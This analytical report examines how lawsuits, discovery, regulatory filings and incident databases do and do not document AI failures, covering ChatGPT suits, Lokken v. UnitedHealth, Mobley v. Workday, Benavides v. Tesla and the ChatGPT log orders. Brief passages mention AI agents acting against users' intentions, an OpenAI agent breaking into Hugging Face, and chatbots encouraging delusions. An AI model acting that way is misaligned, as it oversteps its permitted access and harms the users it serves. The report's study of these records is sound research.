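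The suits against OpenAI are more numerous and at an earlier stage. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought 12 of them together, including Raine, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the move and the Raine family opposed it. In August, the new judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

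In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In Florida, OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If OpenAI wins on the duty to warn, the court may never examine what ChatGPT told the gunman.

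Another 13 complaints followed on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products are safe. The examples range from encouraging delusions to giving poor tax advice. The states also cite AI agents acting against their users' intentions, relying on OpenAI's own account of how its agent broke into Hugging Face.

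The thirteen complaints provide fewer than thirteen independent accounts, because the eight states share lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages. A dataset built from the states' complaints could count the Hugging Face incident eight times, although every version goes back to one disclosure by OpenAI.

Lawyers who work for different clients also share wording. The Raine family's complaint describes ChatGPT's design in a passage of about 35 words that begins "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details". Other law firms used the same passage in their request to coordinate the cases. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces that request with a warning that it is a "partisan presentation". Each family's chat records are separate evidence about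 ChatGPT, but repeated claims about why OpenAI designed it as it did may all come from one lawyer's draft.

### Lokken v. UnitedHealth and the 90% figure

Many complaints concern automated decisions, where there is no conversation to quote. Gene Lokken, aged 91, went to a nursing home after a fall. A complaint filed by his estate and others in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth, his insurer, stopped paying for his care while his doctors thought he still needed it. The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients.

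The plaintiffs allege that patients or their families win over 90% of appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. News headlines presented the first figure as a "90% error rate" for the program.

The share of denials that were wrong can't be calculated from these two figures. Suppose UnitedHealth issued 100,000 denials. At a 0.2% appeal rate, patients appealed 200 of them, and at a 90% reversal rate, they won 180 and lost 20. Assume for now that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. Nobody reviewed the other 99,800, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% (180 denials), if all of those were right, to 99.98% (99,980 denials), if all of them were wrong.

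The sample is not too small. If independent doctors had reviewed 200 denials chosen at random and reversed 180, the true rate would very likely lie between about 85% and 93%. The trouble is that patients chose which denials to appeal, and someone with a strong case has more reason to try. The possible error rates therefore depend on how much likelier a wrongly denied patient was to appeal than a rightly denied one:

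| Share of denials that were wrong | Wrongly denied patients who appealed | Rightly denied patients who appealed | Ratio of the two appeal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 20 of 99,000 (0.02%) | 891 |
| 10% | 180 of 10,000 (1.8%) | 20 of 90,000 (0.022%) | 81 |
| 50% | 180 of 50,000 (0.36%) | 20 of 50,000 (0.04%) | 9 |
| 90% | 180 of 90,000 (0.2%) | 20 of 10,000 (0.2%) | 1 |
| 99% | 180 of 99,000 (0.18%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 0.09 |

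Every row fits the complaint's figures exactly, but some are more plausible than others. It would be surprising if patients were 891 times as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a correct one. A ratio of 9 seems quite possible, because appealing takes effort and few people bother when they expect to lose. The ratio could also fall below 1 if the sickest patients, whose denials were most clearly wrong, were the least able to appeal. Any claim about the error rate therefore needs a justification for the ratio it assumes.

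The 0.2% figure may also come from the wrong kind of insurance. It matches what KFF, a health policy research group, found for plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021. Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the government's insurance for older people. KFF found that patients and doctors appealed 9.9% of Medicare Advantage denials of advance approval in 2022, and that insurers at least partly reversed 83% of the denials appealed. For 100,000 denials, that means about 9,900 appeals and 8,200 reversals, and the share of wrong denials could still be anywhere from 8% to 98%. These figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and many kinds of treatment, so they don't measure nH Predict either.

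A reversed denial was not necessarily wrong, since an insurer may reverse it because the doctor has sent in new records or because paying is cheaper than arguing. Even a perfect count of wrong denials would not give the program's error rate, because it would leave out every case in which the program's estimate led to the right amount of care, or to too much.

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company says that the program is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth disciplined employees who departed from the program's estimates. If that is true, the estimates worked much like coverage decisions in practice.

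In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, and let the two based on the insurance contract go ahead. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would decide on coverage. The surviving claims depend mostly on whether software made those decisions instead, so the plaintiffs could win without anyone measuring how often the software was wrong. Since then, the parties have mainly disputed which documents UnitedHealth must hand over.

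### Lessons drawn from health-care suits

Researchers have used complaints like this one to recommend changes to medical AI. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, looked for US cases in which AI affected a task that doctors normally perform. They took 12 entries from two databases of lawsuits and 19 reported harms from AIAAIC, a public catalogue of AI incidents and controversies. They sorted all 31 by task, using a list of ten tasks they had drawn up with a doctor.

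Eleven of the 12 legal entries concerned clinical decisions, meaning what care a patient should get. In all 11, an insurer or a state government was using the AI, not a doctor. The same was true of nine of the 12 reported harms involving clinical decisions. None of the 31 entries involved a claim against a doctor for using AI. Mansi and Riedl conclude that designers have concentrated too much on explaining AI to doctors. They want legal responsibility to cover everyone whose AI affects a patient's care, and tools that help patients' lawyers challenge the AI's decisions.

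They also noticed that states generally stopped using a disputed system sooner than private companies did, because judges ordered them to. Doctors' tools that performed badly often disappeared after users complained, without a lawsuit. If that pattern is general, lawsuits will overrepresent systems whose users don't suffer from the errors. A doctor with a bad diagnostic tool has a reason to stop using it, while an insurer may save money with a program that denies too much care.

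The 12 legal entries cover only ten lawsuits, because Lokken and a case against the insurer Cigna appear in both databases. One of the ten, *Humana v. Kennedy*, looks misplaced. In that case the insurer is suing the US health secretary, so it is unlikely to be about a patient's denied care. That leaves about eight separate suits about clinical decisions, not 11. The recommendations do not depend on the exact number, but "11 of 12" is weak evidence of where medical AI fails.

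Mansi and Riedl say their cases are not representative. Lawyers can bring one class action for thousands of patients who received similar denials, but a single doctor's mistake with an AI tool produces at most one small malpractice suit, probably in a state court that neither database covers well. The absence of claims against doctors is therefore only weak evidence that they rarely make mistakes with AI.

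A more serious problem is that the paper often presents allegations as facts. It describes insurers' AI tools as having "overruled" doctors, which the plaintiffs in Lokken have to prove and UnitedHealth denies. If UnitedHealth won, the proposal to help patients' lawyers would still make sense, but the claim that these programs made the decisions would no longer hold.

### Mobley v. Workday

The patients in Lokken knew that their own doctors disagreed with the insurer, but a job applicant whom software unfairly rejects may have nothing to compare the rejection with. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and every one turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

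A hundred rejections are not strong evidence on their own. If each application had an independent 2% chance of success, about 13% of people who sent 100 would get nothing. A more informative detail is that Mobley applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which strongly suggests that no person read the application. The timing doesn't show that AI read it, because an employer can also set a simple rule that rejects anyone without a certain qualification.

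The alleged harm is visible only across many applicants. Suppose 10,000 people under 40 and 10,000 people over 40 apply with similar qualifications, and the software passes 3,000 of the younger group and 2,100 of the older group. At the younger group's rate, another 900 older people would have passed. But the software rejected 7,900 older people, and even someone with all the data could not say which 900 of them would have passed. An applicant can't report this failure to an incident database, because no single rejection is clearly an error.

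Workday says its customers, not its software, make hiring decisions. In 2024 the judge held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that the software was biased. The plaintiffs would need pass rates by age and information about qualifications to show bias, and Workday and its customers hold most of that data.

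Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, as part of its argument that notifying everyone affected would be impractical. The figure does not indicate whether the software was biased, but at that scale even a small difference in pass rates, if there was one, could cause a lot of harm.

### Choosing complaints worth using

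A complaint is most useful to a safety researcher when it includes records that someone else can check. Complete logs are better than quotations, which are better than a lawyer's summary. Dates matter because companies change their models without renaming them. "GPT-4o" covers many releases, as the misplaced admission in Raine shows, so a date may be the only way to work out which version a person used.

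The cases differ a good deal on these points:

| | Raine | Lokken | Mobley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what the system did | Quoted chats, with transcripts before the court | Denials of care, but no output from the program across patients | Rejections, but no scores |
| Dates | Some messages timed to the minute | Dates of care and denials | One rejection timed to the minute |
| System and version | GPT-4o, exact release unstated | nH Predict, no version | Workday's screening tools, no version |
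| What the defendant accepts | The conversations took place | It used the program, as a guide | Employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software |

The last row comes from defendants' replies and other statements, which get less news coverage than complaints. In a federal case, the defendant's answer must normally respond to each numbered paragraph of the complaint, and any factual allegation it does not deny counts as admitted. A researcher can compare the two documents to find which facts are no longer in dispute.

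California's state courts, where the Raine case is pending, often let a defendant deny an entire complaint in one sentence. Such a general denial shows almost nothing about which facts the company really disputes, so the specific statements in the rest of its answer are more useful.

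## What pre-trial disclosure brings out and what stays sealed

A complaint and the defendant's answer show what the two sides disagree about. Discovery is the main way to find out who is right. The public sees only part of what discovery brings out, because the lawyers are allowed to read much more than they can publish.

### How a document reaches the public

In a US federal case, an internal document usually has to get through these steps:

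1. **Request.** One side asks for it in writing, for example for every test of how a chatbot answers questions about suicide.
2. **Objection.** The other side hands over what it accepts it must and objects to the rest. Federal rules limit discovery to material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case, so most objections attack one or the other.
3. **Ruling.** If the lawyers can't agree, a judge decides. In many courts a magistrate judge, who handles such disputes for the trial judge, rules first.
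4. **Protective order.** The judge limits who may see confidential material, often to the lawyers and the experts they hire.
5. **Inspection.** The experts examine it. For code or training data, they may have to work on a computer that the company controls.
6. **Filing.** A lawyer who wants the judge to rely on the document files it with the court. Court files are open by default, so the company asks the judge to seal the document or black out parts of it.
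7. **Trial.** Lawyers show the exhibit to the jury in open court, where it is much harder to keep secret.

Since most cases settle before trial, researchers depend heavily on what lawyers attach to their motions.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo.

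After a crash, a Tesla normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video of what the car's systems detected and did. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the dispute over this file.

The plaintiffs' lawyers began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla gave them footage from the front camera and some logs, but maintained that the car had never sent the snapshot. The company had searched its servers under two identification numbers and found nothing. Two hearings in 2024 changed little. In August 2024, the lawyers got the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Both sides inspected the hardware that October. Tesla still produced no snapshot, but the plaintiffs' experts recovered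 all of it, along with proof that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted to having had the file all along.

One of those experts, a hacker known as greentheonly, found the key data within minutes on a laptop in a Starbucks near Miami airport, according to a Washington Post account quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025).

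The recovery let the plaintiffs make their own video of what the car had detected. They also argued that logs Tesla had produced late would prove that the car's radar picked up the SUV over 350 feet away. At 62 mph, a car takes just under four seconds to cover that distance, which is enough time for a warning or some braking. However, a radar echo doesn't show that the software recognised a parked vehicle.

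The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately withholding the snapshot and trying to delete it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against the company without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused. She found Tesla negligent but was not persuaded that it had "willfully withheld information", and she ordered it to pay the costs of recovering and testing the data. A dataset should therefore have separate entries for Tesla's admission that it had the file, the judge's finding of negligence, and the unproved allegation of a cover-up.

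In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, and Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). A reversal would not undo the recovery of the data.

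The public nearly missed all this. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement that would have avoided the trial. Bloom also issued her order on the missing data under seal, three months before the trial, though it is now public on GovInfo.

In another wrongful death case, a judge found that Tesla had failed to hand over thousands of pages of reports. Four days before the hearing on penalties, its lawyers delivered about 123,000 pages that the judge called "virtually useless", Electrek reported.

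### Needing evidence to ask for evidence

The plaintiffs in Benavides were lucky that the police had kept a second copy, because in most AI cases the company has the only one. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) studied how companies and public agencies resist requests for such material. They chose 13 cases or groups of cases from their own knowledge, a casebook, the news and legal searches, so their collection shows which arguments recur but not how often.

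| Argument against access | Example | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the method is enough | TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program | California refused the source code in 2015 |
| The developer's own tests are enough | TrueAllele | New Jersey disagreed in 2021, partly because the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies |
| People made the decisions, not the software | UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Refused to limit discovery to that question at first, but denied access to the source code |
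| The system is a trade secret | Houston's scores for rating teachers | Left the code secret, but let the teachers' due process claim proceed |
| Disclosure would invade privacy | Michigan's benefit fraud detector | Ordered the state to hand over a list of about 44,000 people |
| Producing it is too much work | Raw data behind Meta's fine-tuning | Refused the request, citing Meta's own description of the data as "massive" |

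Cen and colleagues list seven things that the company usually has and its opponent lacks: the model, its data, internal documents about its design, logs of its use, expertise, computing power, and the technical infrastructure for running tests. They point out that having one can often make up for lacking another. For example, a rejected job applicant who can't inspect a hiring model might learn as much by sending it thousands of test applications.

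A party seeking disclosure has to explain why it needs the material, which is often impossible without having seen it. Cen and colleagues call the result the "privatization of proof".

In Mobley's case against Workday, for example, the plaintiffs asked for data from any bias tests of the company's screening tool. Workday answered that no such data existed because the tool is "an algorithm, not a model". The plaintiffs pointed to a Workday fact sheet that describes statistical testing for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer. The plaintiffs also asked for records of which applicants had passed. Workday replied that these belong to its customers, and the customers referred the plaintiffs back to Workday, whose servers hold the data.

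### The DNA software cases

TrueAllele is a program that analyses DNA from several people mixed together and estimates how much more probable the sample would be if a suspect had contributed to it than if not. Defendants in criminal cases have asked for its source code to check whether the program does what its maker claims. Courts refused in 21 of the 24 cases in which the two sides contested the request, which is the only count Cen and colleagues give.

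In *State v. Pickett*, the New Jersey court that granted access in 2021 called the earlier rulings a "house of cards" because each had relied uncritically on the same evidence from the developer, so those 21 refusals are not independent judgments. All 24 cases also concern one program in criminal trials, so they are weak evidence of how often a judge would refuse logs in a civil suit over a chatbot.

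The defence in *Pickett* succeeded partly because of a different program, FST, which uses a similar method. A federal judge had ordered FST's developers to disclose its code in 2016, and an audit then showed that the program left out some DNA locations that carried little information. Nobody could have learned this from the documentation, and the omission made the evidence against defendants look stronger than it was.

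That audit gave the *Pickett* defence grounds to request the code without having seen it, because it showed that reading such a program's code can reveal an error that a description of the program would not show. In all three cases where courts ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code, the defence could point to errors that reviewers had found in comparable software. One disclosure may therefore make the next easier to obtain, though the evidence is only three cases.

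Restrictive terms can also make access nearly useless. TrueAllele's maker had offered the *Pickett* defence access at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with only handwritten notes allowed and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found that these terms made a meaningful review impossible.

### A proposed test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test. In the first step, the judge denies the request for access if the requesting party could already prove its claim without it, or couldn't prove it even with everything the company has.

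Second, the judge compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access that would let the party reproduce the basic facts of its claim. For a biased hiring tool, that might mean permission to send it test applications. The request passes if

benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access ÷ risk of baseline access

where the risk is the company's expected loss from disclosure. Third, the company may offer a substitute, such as a neutral expert's review. The substitute must be just as useful for proving the point and must not lower the ratio.

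The weak part is how they measure benefit. They use the amount that the requesting party would have to spend to get equivalent access on its own, not how much the access would help prove the claim. This makes expensive things look useful. Suppose an applicant asks for a hiring model's weights, and the company puts the chance of a leak at 10%:

| | Test applications (baseline) | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
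| Cost of getting the equivalent independently | $50,000 | $20 million |
| Expected loss to the company | $10,000 | $2 million |
| Ratio | 5 | 10 |

Cen and colleagues expect requests for the weights to fail if test applications would reveal the bias just as well, but in this example one passes their formula. The third step doesn't change the result, because the company's obvious substitute, test applications, would cut the ratio from 10 to 5.

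Judges can estimate how much evidence will prove before seeing it, although, as Cen and colleagues point out, nobody can know. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case that Cen and colleagues cite as a model, the court ordered a search of a sample of old backup tapes before deciding whether the rest were worth restoring. Another problem with the formula is that its figure for risk would come mostly from the company. The first and third steps are useful without the formula, since they make both sides discuss what the evidence is for.

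### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. Most of the case concerns training, which is not an AI failure. But a chatbot that reproduces a paywalled article is doing something its developer did not intend, and finding out how often that happens requires reading real conversations.

The publishers learned in November 2024 that OpenAI had not been preserving ChatGPT's output logs since they sued, almost a year earlier. The court then made a series of orders:

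- In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted.
- That duty ended in September 2025 by agreement. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, but from then on only logs linked to web domains that the publishers named.
- Late in 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.
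- In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders.

OpenAI objected that this would expose millions of people's private conversations for almost no benefit. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), the publishers had conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, might show copying. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI offered to search for the relevant conversations itself. In a joint filing, the newspapers called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

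Wang thought that conversations without any copied articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she thought privacy was sufficiently protected by the smaller sample (OpenAI has tens of billions of logs), the removal of identifying details and the protective order.

The privacy objection deserves more weight than the publishers gave it. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, jobs and families, and removing names doesn't always make what they say anonymous. But the alternative was to trust OpenAI's own search, and a company's search can miss records whether or not it acts in bad faith. Tesla's search had missed a file on its own servers. Cen and colleagues recount that in a copyright case against Meta, a company witness testified that Meta had found no record of what it had downloaded,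 and Meta later produced the download logs.

OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers' experts found a similar rate for the Times and the Daily News group, 0.00011%, or about 22 in 20 million, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The close agreement between opposing experts is some reason to trust the number. The rate is tiny, but if the sample is representative, it would still mean about 12,000 copies in every 10 billion conversations.

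The publishers dispute that it is. In a July 2026 motion for penalties, News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations or compressed them, making them unsearchable. A lawyer for the Daily News accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026)). If the missing conversations differed from the rest, both sides' experts could agree on a rate that is wrong for ChatGPT as a whole.

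The protective order keeps the 20 million conversations within the case, so independent researchers can't check them or use them to study other failures, such as bad medical advice, which the logs probably contain plenty of. Researchers can read only the lawyers' summaries, and even those have gaps. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its main brief asking to win without a trial, is public only in a redacted version.

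In September 2026, internal messages unsealed in the copyright case against OpenAI showed that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). These messages became public because they bear on the publishers' lost sales. A message about a safety fault would have had no reason to be in the court file. As of early November, the judge had not ruled on whether the case needs a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

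### How cases end without the evidence

A settlement ends discovery even if it is incomplete. Houston's school district used a company's secret formula to decide which teachers to dismiss. The teachers' expert saw part of the code under a protective order but couldn't reproduce the scores, because each teacher's score depended on the data of every other teacher. The district then settled, promising not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify. The teachers got most of what they wanted, but the public never learned how many scores were wrong.

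For almost two years, Michigan used an automated fraud detector to accuse people of cheating on unemployment benefits without any human review. Three sets of lawsuits ended in settlements between 2017 and 2024, and none gave the plaintiffs full access to the system. During the litigation, the state admitted that several contractors' mailboxes no longer existed, including some deleted after the duty to preserve them began. The best error figure came from the state's auditor general, whose review of more than 22,000 fraud findings showed that 93% involved no fraud. That figure does not depend on who chose to appeal, unlike the 90% that Cen and colleagues repeat as an error rate for UnitedHealth, which is the share of appeals that patients allegedly won.

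In Idaho, disabled people sued over a program that had cut their care budgets, and the court's judgment ordered the state to disclose the program's training data, its weights, and the inputs and outputs for each person. The plaintiffs also asked for records of accuracy tests, but there were none because the state had never tested the program.

Protective orders also still apply after the case ends. They commonly require each side to then return or destroy the other's confidential documents, so a plaintiff's expert who has found a dangerous fault may have to delete the proof and keep the fault secret.

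Many companies' terms of service require customers to arbitrate disputes, which keeps even more out of public view. An arbitrator can usually order some disclosure, but less than a judge would, and complaints and exhibits don't go into a public file. If ten customers separately arbitrate over the same faulty chatbot, the tenth may have to start without any of the evidence the first nine obtained.

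### When the company fails

About nine months after settling with Megan Garcia and other families, Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as reported in Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Creditors could now sell its users' conversations.

Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of Character.AI's user chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, which the court still has to approve. The company announced that user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

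That exception is good for children's privacy, but the lawsuits were mostly about children, so the conversations that matter most as evidence will stay with a company that is closing down. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company but doesn't cancel its duty to keep evidence for them. Once the bankruptcy case closes, there may be nobody left to pay for the storage or answer a subpoena.

Chats are also only part of the record. The buyer needs the current models and user accounts to run the service, but has little use for old safety tests, moderation logs, staff messages about complaints or retired versions of the models. If the retired versions disappear, a saved transcript can still show what a chatbot told a teenager in 2024, but nobody can run that version again to find out how often it would have told others the same thing.

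The bankruptcy court could order the company to leave a copy with a neutral custodian and let experts see it under a protective order, much as Wang did with the ChatGPT logs. Someone would have to ask for that and pay for it, and the creditors would prefer that the money go to them. Families who settled have less reason to ask than those who may still want to sue, some of whom may not yet know they have a case.

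## What legal records and incident databases each miss

If a family never learns that it has a legal case, there will be no court record of what happened, though a journalist may still report it. Legal records can also contain evidence that journalists can't get. When the FTC investigated Rite Aid, for example, it found false facial recognition matches that reporters had no way to count.

The table compares the main kinds of record. Each exact delay comes from a single case, so it may not be typical.

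| Record | Who is covered | What triggers an entry | Delay | Technical detail | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report (10-K) | Listed companies | A risk or lawsuit that may matter to investors | Up to a year or more | Very little | Many warnings, few actual failures |
| Prospectus (S-1) | Companies about to sell shares to the public | The share sale | Weeks to years | Little | Towards dangers that investors might sue over |
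| Write-down or restatement | Listed companies | A large loss or an accounting error | One to four months (Zillow) | Little, unless executives explain more to analysts | Towards failures that cost the company money |
| Regulator's order or complaint | Companies within the agency's powers | An investigation that finds signs of a violation | Over three years (Rite Aid) | Sometimes exact counts | Towards false claims and cases that are cheap to prove |
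| Vehicle recall report | Makers of vehicles and their software | A safety defect | Ten weeks (Waymo and school buses) | Often a full explanation | Towards defects the company accepts or regulators press |
| Court opinion | Parties to lawsuits | A dispute that needs a written decision | 15 months (Air Canada) | Usually little | Towards copyright, AI washing and invented citations |
| Complaint | Anyone a plaintiff can sue | An injury and someone willing to bring the case | Four months (Raine) | Long quotations, little on how the system works | Towards severe harm, told from one side |
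| Discovery material | Parties whose cases last long enough | A court filing or a trial exhibit | Six years (Benavides) | The most | Towards cases that do not settle early |
| Incident database | Anyone in the news | A report that an editor or a program accepts | Depends on the press | Usually little | Towards famous companies and surprising events |

### What legal records add

Legal records mainly add internal company figures, explanations of causes, and admissions. The AIID has no legal power to demand explanations from companies, but it has tried to collect them. In 2023 its editors began tagging reports that contained an official response from whoever had built or used the system.

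Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the database as of March 2025, when it had 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. The editors had tagged 163 of the reports as responses. Only five of these were official statements that the company had volunteered, and none of the five had enough technical detail for other developers to learn much from.

One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Another came from the operator of a security robot that ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. More often, a spokesperson answered a journalist's question, sometimes by blaming somebody else. When a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor it.

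Waymo's recall report on school buses was far more useful, as it traced the fault to one software release. The law required Waymo to write that report but did not require Microsoft to explain Tay.

### What legal records lose

Most legal records begin with an injury or a financial loss, so they leave out near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI failures are similar, which is only a guess, a collection of lawsuits omits most of the events that engineers could learn from. The AI Incident Database probably misses most near misses too, because it depends on a journalist hearing about them and finding them interesting.

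Many AI companies, still including OpenAI, have no listed shares and file no 10-K. News-based databases also cover unlisted companies. Richards and colleagues found that large technology companies, including OpenAI, had built or deployed the system in 35% of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

Some people cannot sue. They may have agreed to arbitration, have no injury that the law recognises, or not know that software made the decision. The press reaches some of them. In 39% of AIID incidents, the people harmed were members of the public going about ordinary life, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. (An incident can involve several groups, so these percentages overlap with others in the study.)

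Legal records and incident databases both miss diffuse harms. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the examples of students who rely too much on AI and AI companions that damage human relationships. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff who was personally injured and a database entry needs an event, but a slow decline in a generation of students' writing ability provides neither.

A harm can also be in a database and still be hard to find. The AI Incident Database had no category for AI's effects on workers, so Ledford had to search for these incidents by keyword, and identified 57 among the 721 in the database. All six incidents found with the word "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 found with "compensation" were relevant.

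### What news-based entries can still teach

Richards and colleagues accept that AIID entries rarely explain technical causes. They argue that the entries are more useful as a record of what people did after a failure.

The main example is a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where AI-generated nude images of female students circulated in 2023. The incident database entry has 21 reports tagged as responses, covering a parent's letter to other parents, the principal's promise to raise awareness, a police investigation, and lawmakers' proposals for new criminal laws. The police had not recovered any of the images, so a criminal court file might have contained very little. Someone studying how a community reacts to an AI harm would learn more from the news stories.

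The database also lets researchers compare reactions to similar events. For example, journalists often blame the driver for a crash involving driver assistance, but when Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, some blamed Tesla. Richards and colleagues think a lack of reaction can be informative too. They found only one response in the group of incidents where a government's use of AI had harmed the public, even though some of those people had been wrongly arrested.

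Some of their other conclusions are less well supported. They suggest that companies respond more seriously to organisations than to individuals, because Microsoft published only a blog post when Tay offended users but opened a formal investigation when an organisation was harmed. Two incidents are too few to support that conclusion.

They also found that nobody knew who had built or used the system in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of incidents tagged with a response. They explain this by saying that people demand more action when there is nobody to hold responsible. That may be true, but the editors had stopped following their own definition of a response and were tagging reactions from victims and politicians. An unknown company cannot respond, so these incidents would have had no responses under the original definition, and the 29% is evidence of public anger rather than of companies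 accepting responsibility.

The interests of a few people also shape what the AIID contains. Most submitters have sent it a single report, while a handful, mostly current or former editors, have sent hundreds. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire by sound, and Richards and colleagues note that a small team of editors submitted many of the reports on police use of AI. One frequent submitter said they stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing or time ran out. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it got.

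### How many failures neither source sees

Insurers could use an estimate of the total number of AI failures, but they lack reliable data on AI incidents, according to Tufts Now. A method biologists use to count fish can estimate the total from two incomplete lists. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a database has 200 AI failures from one year, legal records describe 60, and 20 failures appear in both. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

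1. Of the 60 failures in legal records, 20 are also in the database, which is one third.
2. If the database caught a third of those, it may have caught a third of all failures.
3. Its 200 entries would then be a third of the total, so the total is about 600.

As a formula:

total ≈ (200 × 60) ÷ 20 = 600

The two lists together contain 240 different failures (200 + 60 − 20), which leaves about 360 that neither contains.

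The calculation works only if being on one list does not affect a failure's chance of being on the other, which is clearly not the case for AI failures. Deaths attract both reporters and lawyers. Lawyers also read about a chatbot in the news and look for clients, and reporters find new complaints and write stories that become database entries.

Suppose there were really 1,200 failures and the press covered 200 of them. Publicity makes a lawsuit more likely, so 10% of the publicised failures produce a legal record, compared with 4% of the other 1,000. That gives 20 legal records from the first group and 40 from the second. As before, there are 200 failures in the press, 60 in legal records and 20 in both, so the formula still gives 600, which is half the true number.

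The estimate could also be too high if companies quickly pay victims to drop lawsuits and keep quiet, because this may prevent news stories and so reduce the overlap. This effect is probably smaller, because reporters watch court dockets for new complaints. If publicity were the only problem, 600 could serve as a rough minimum.

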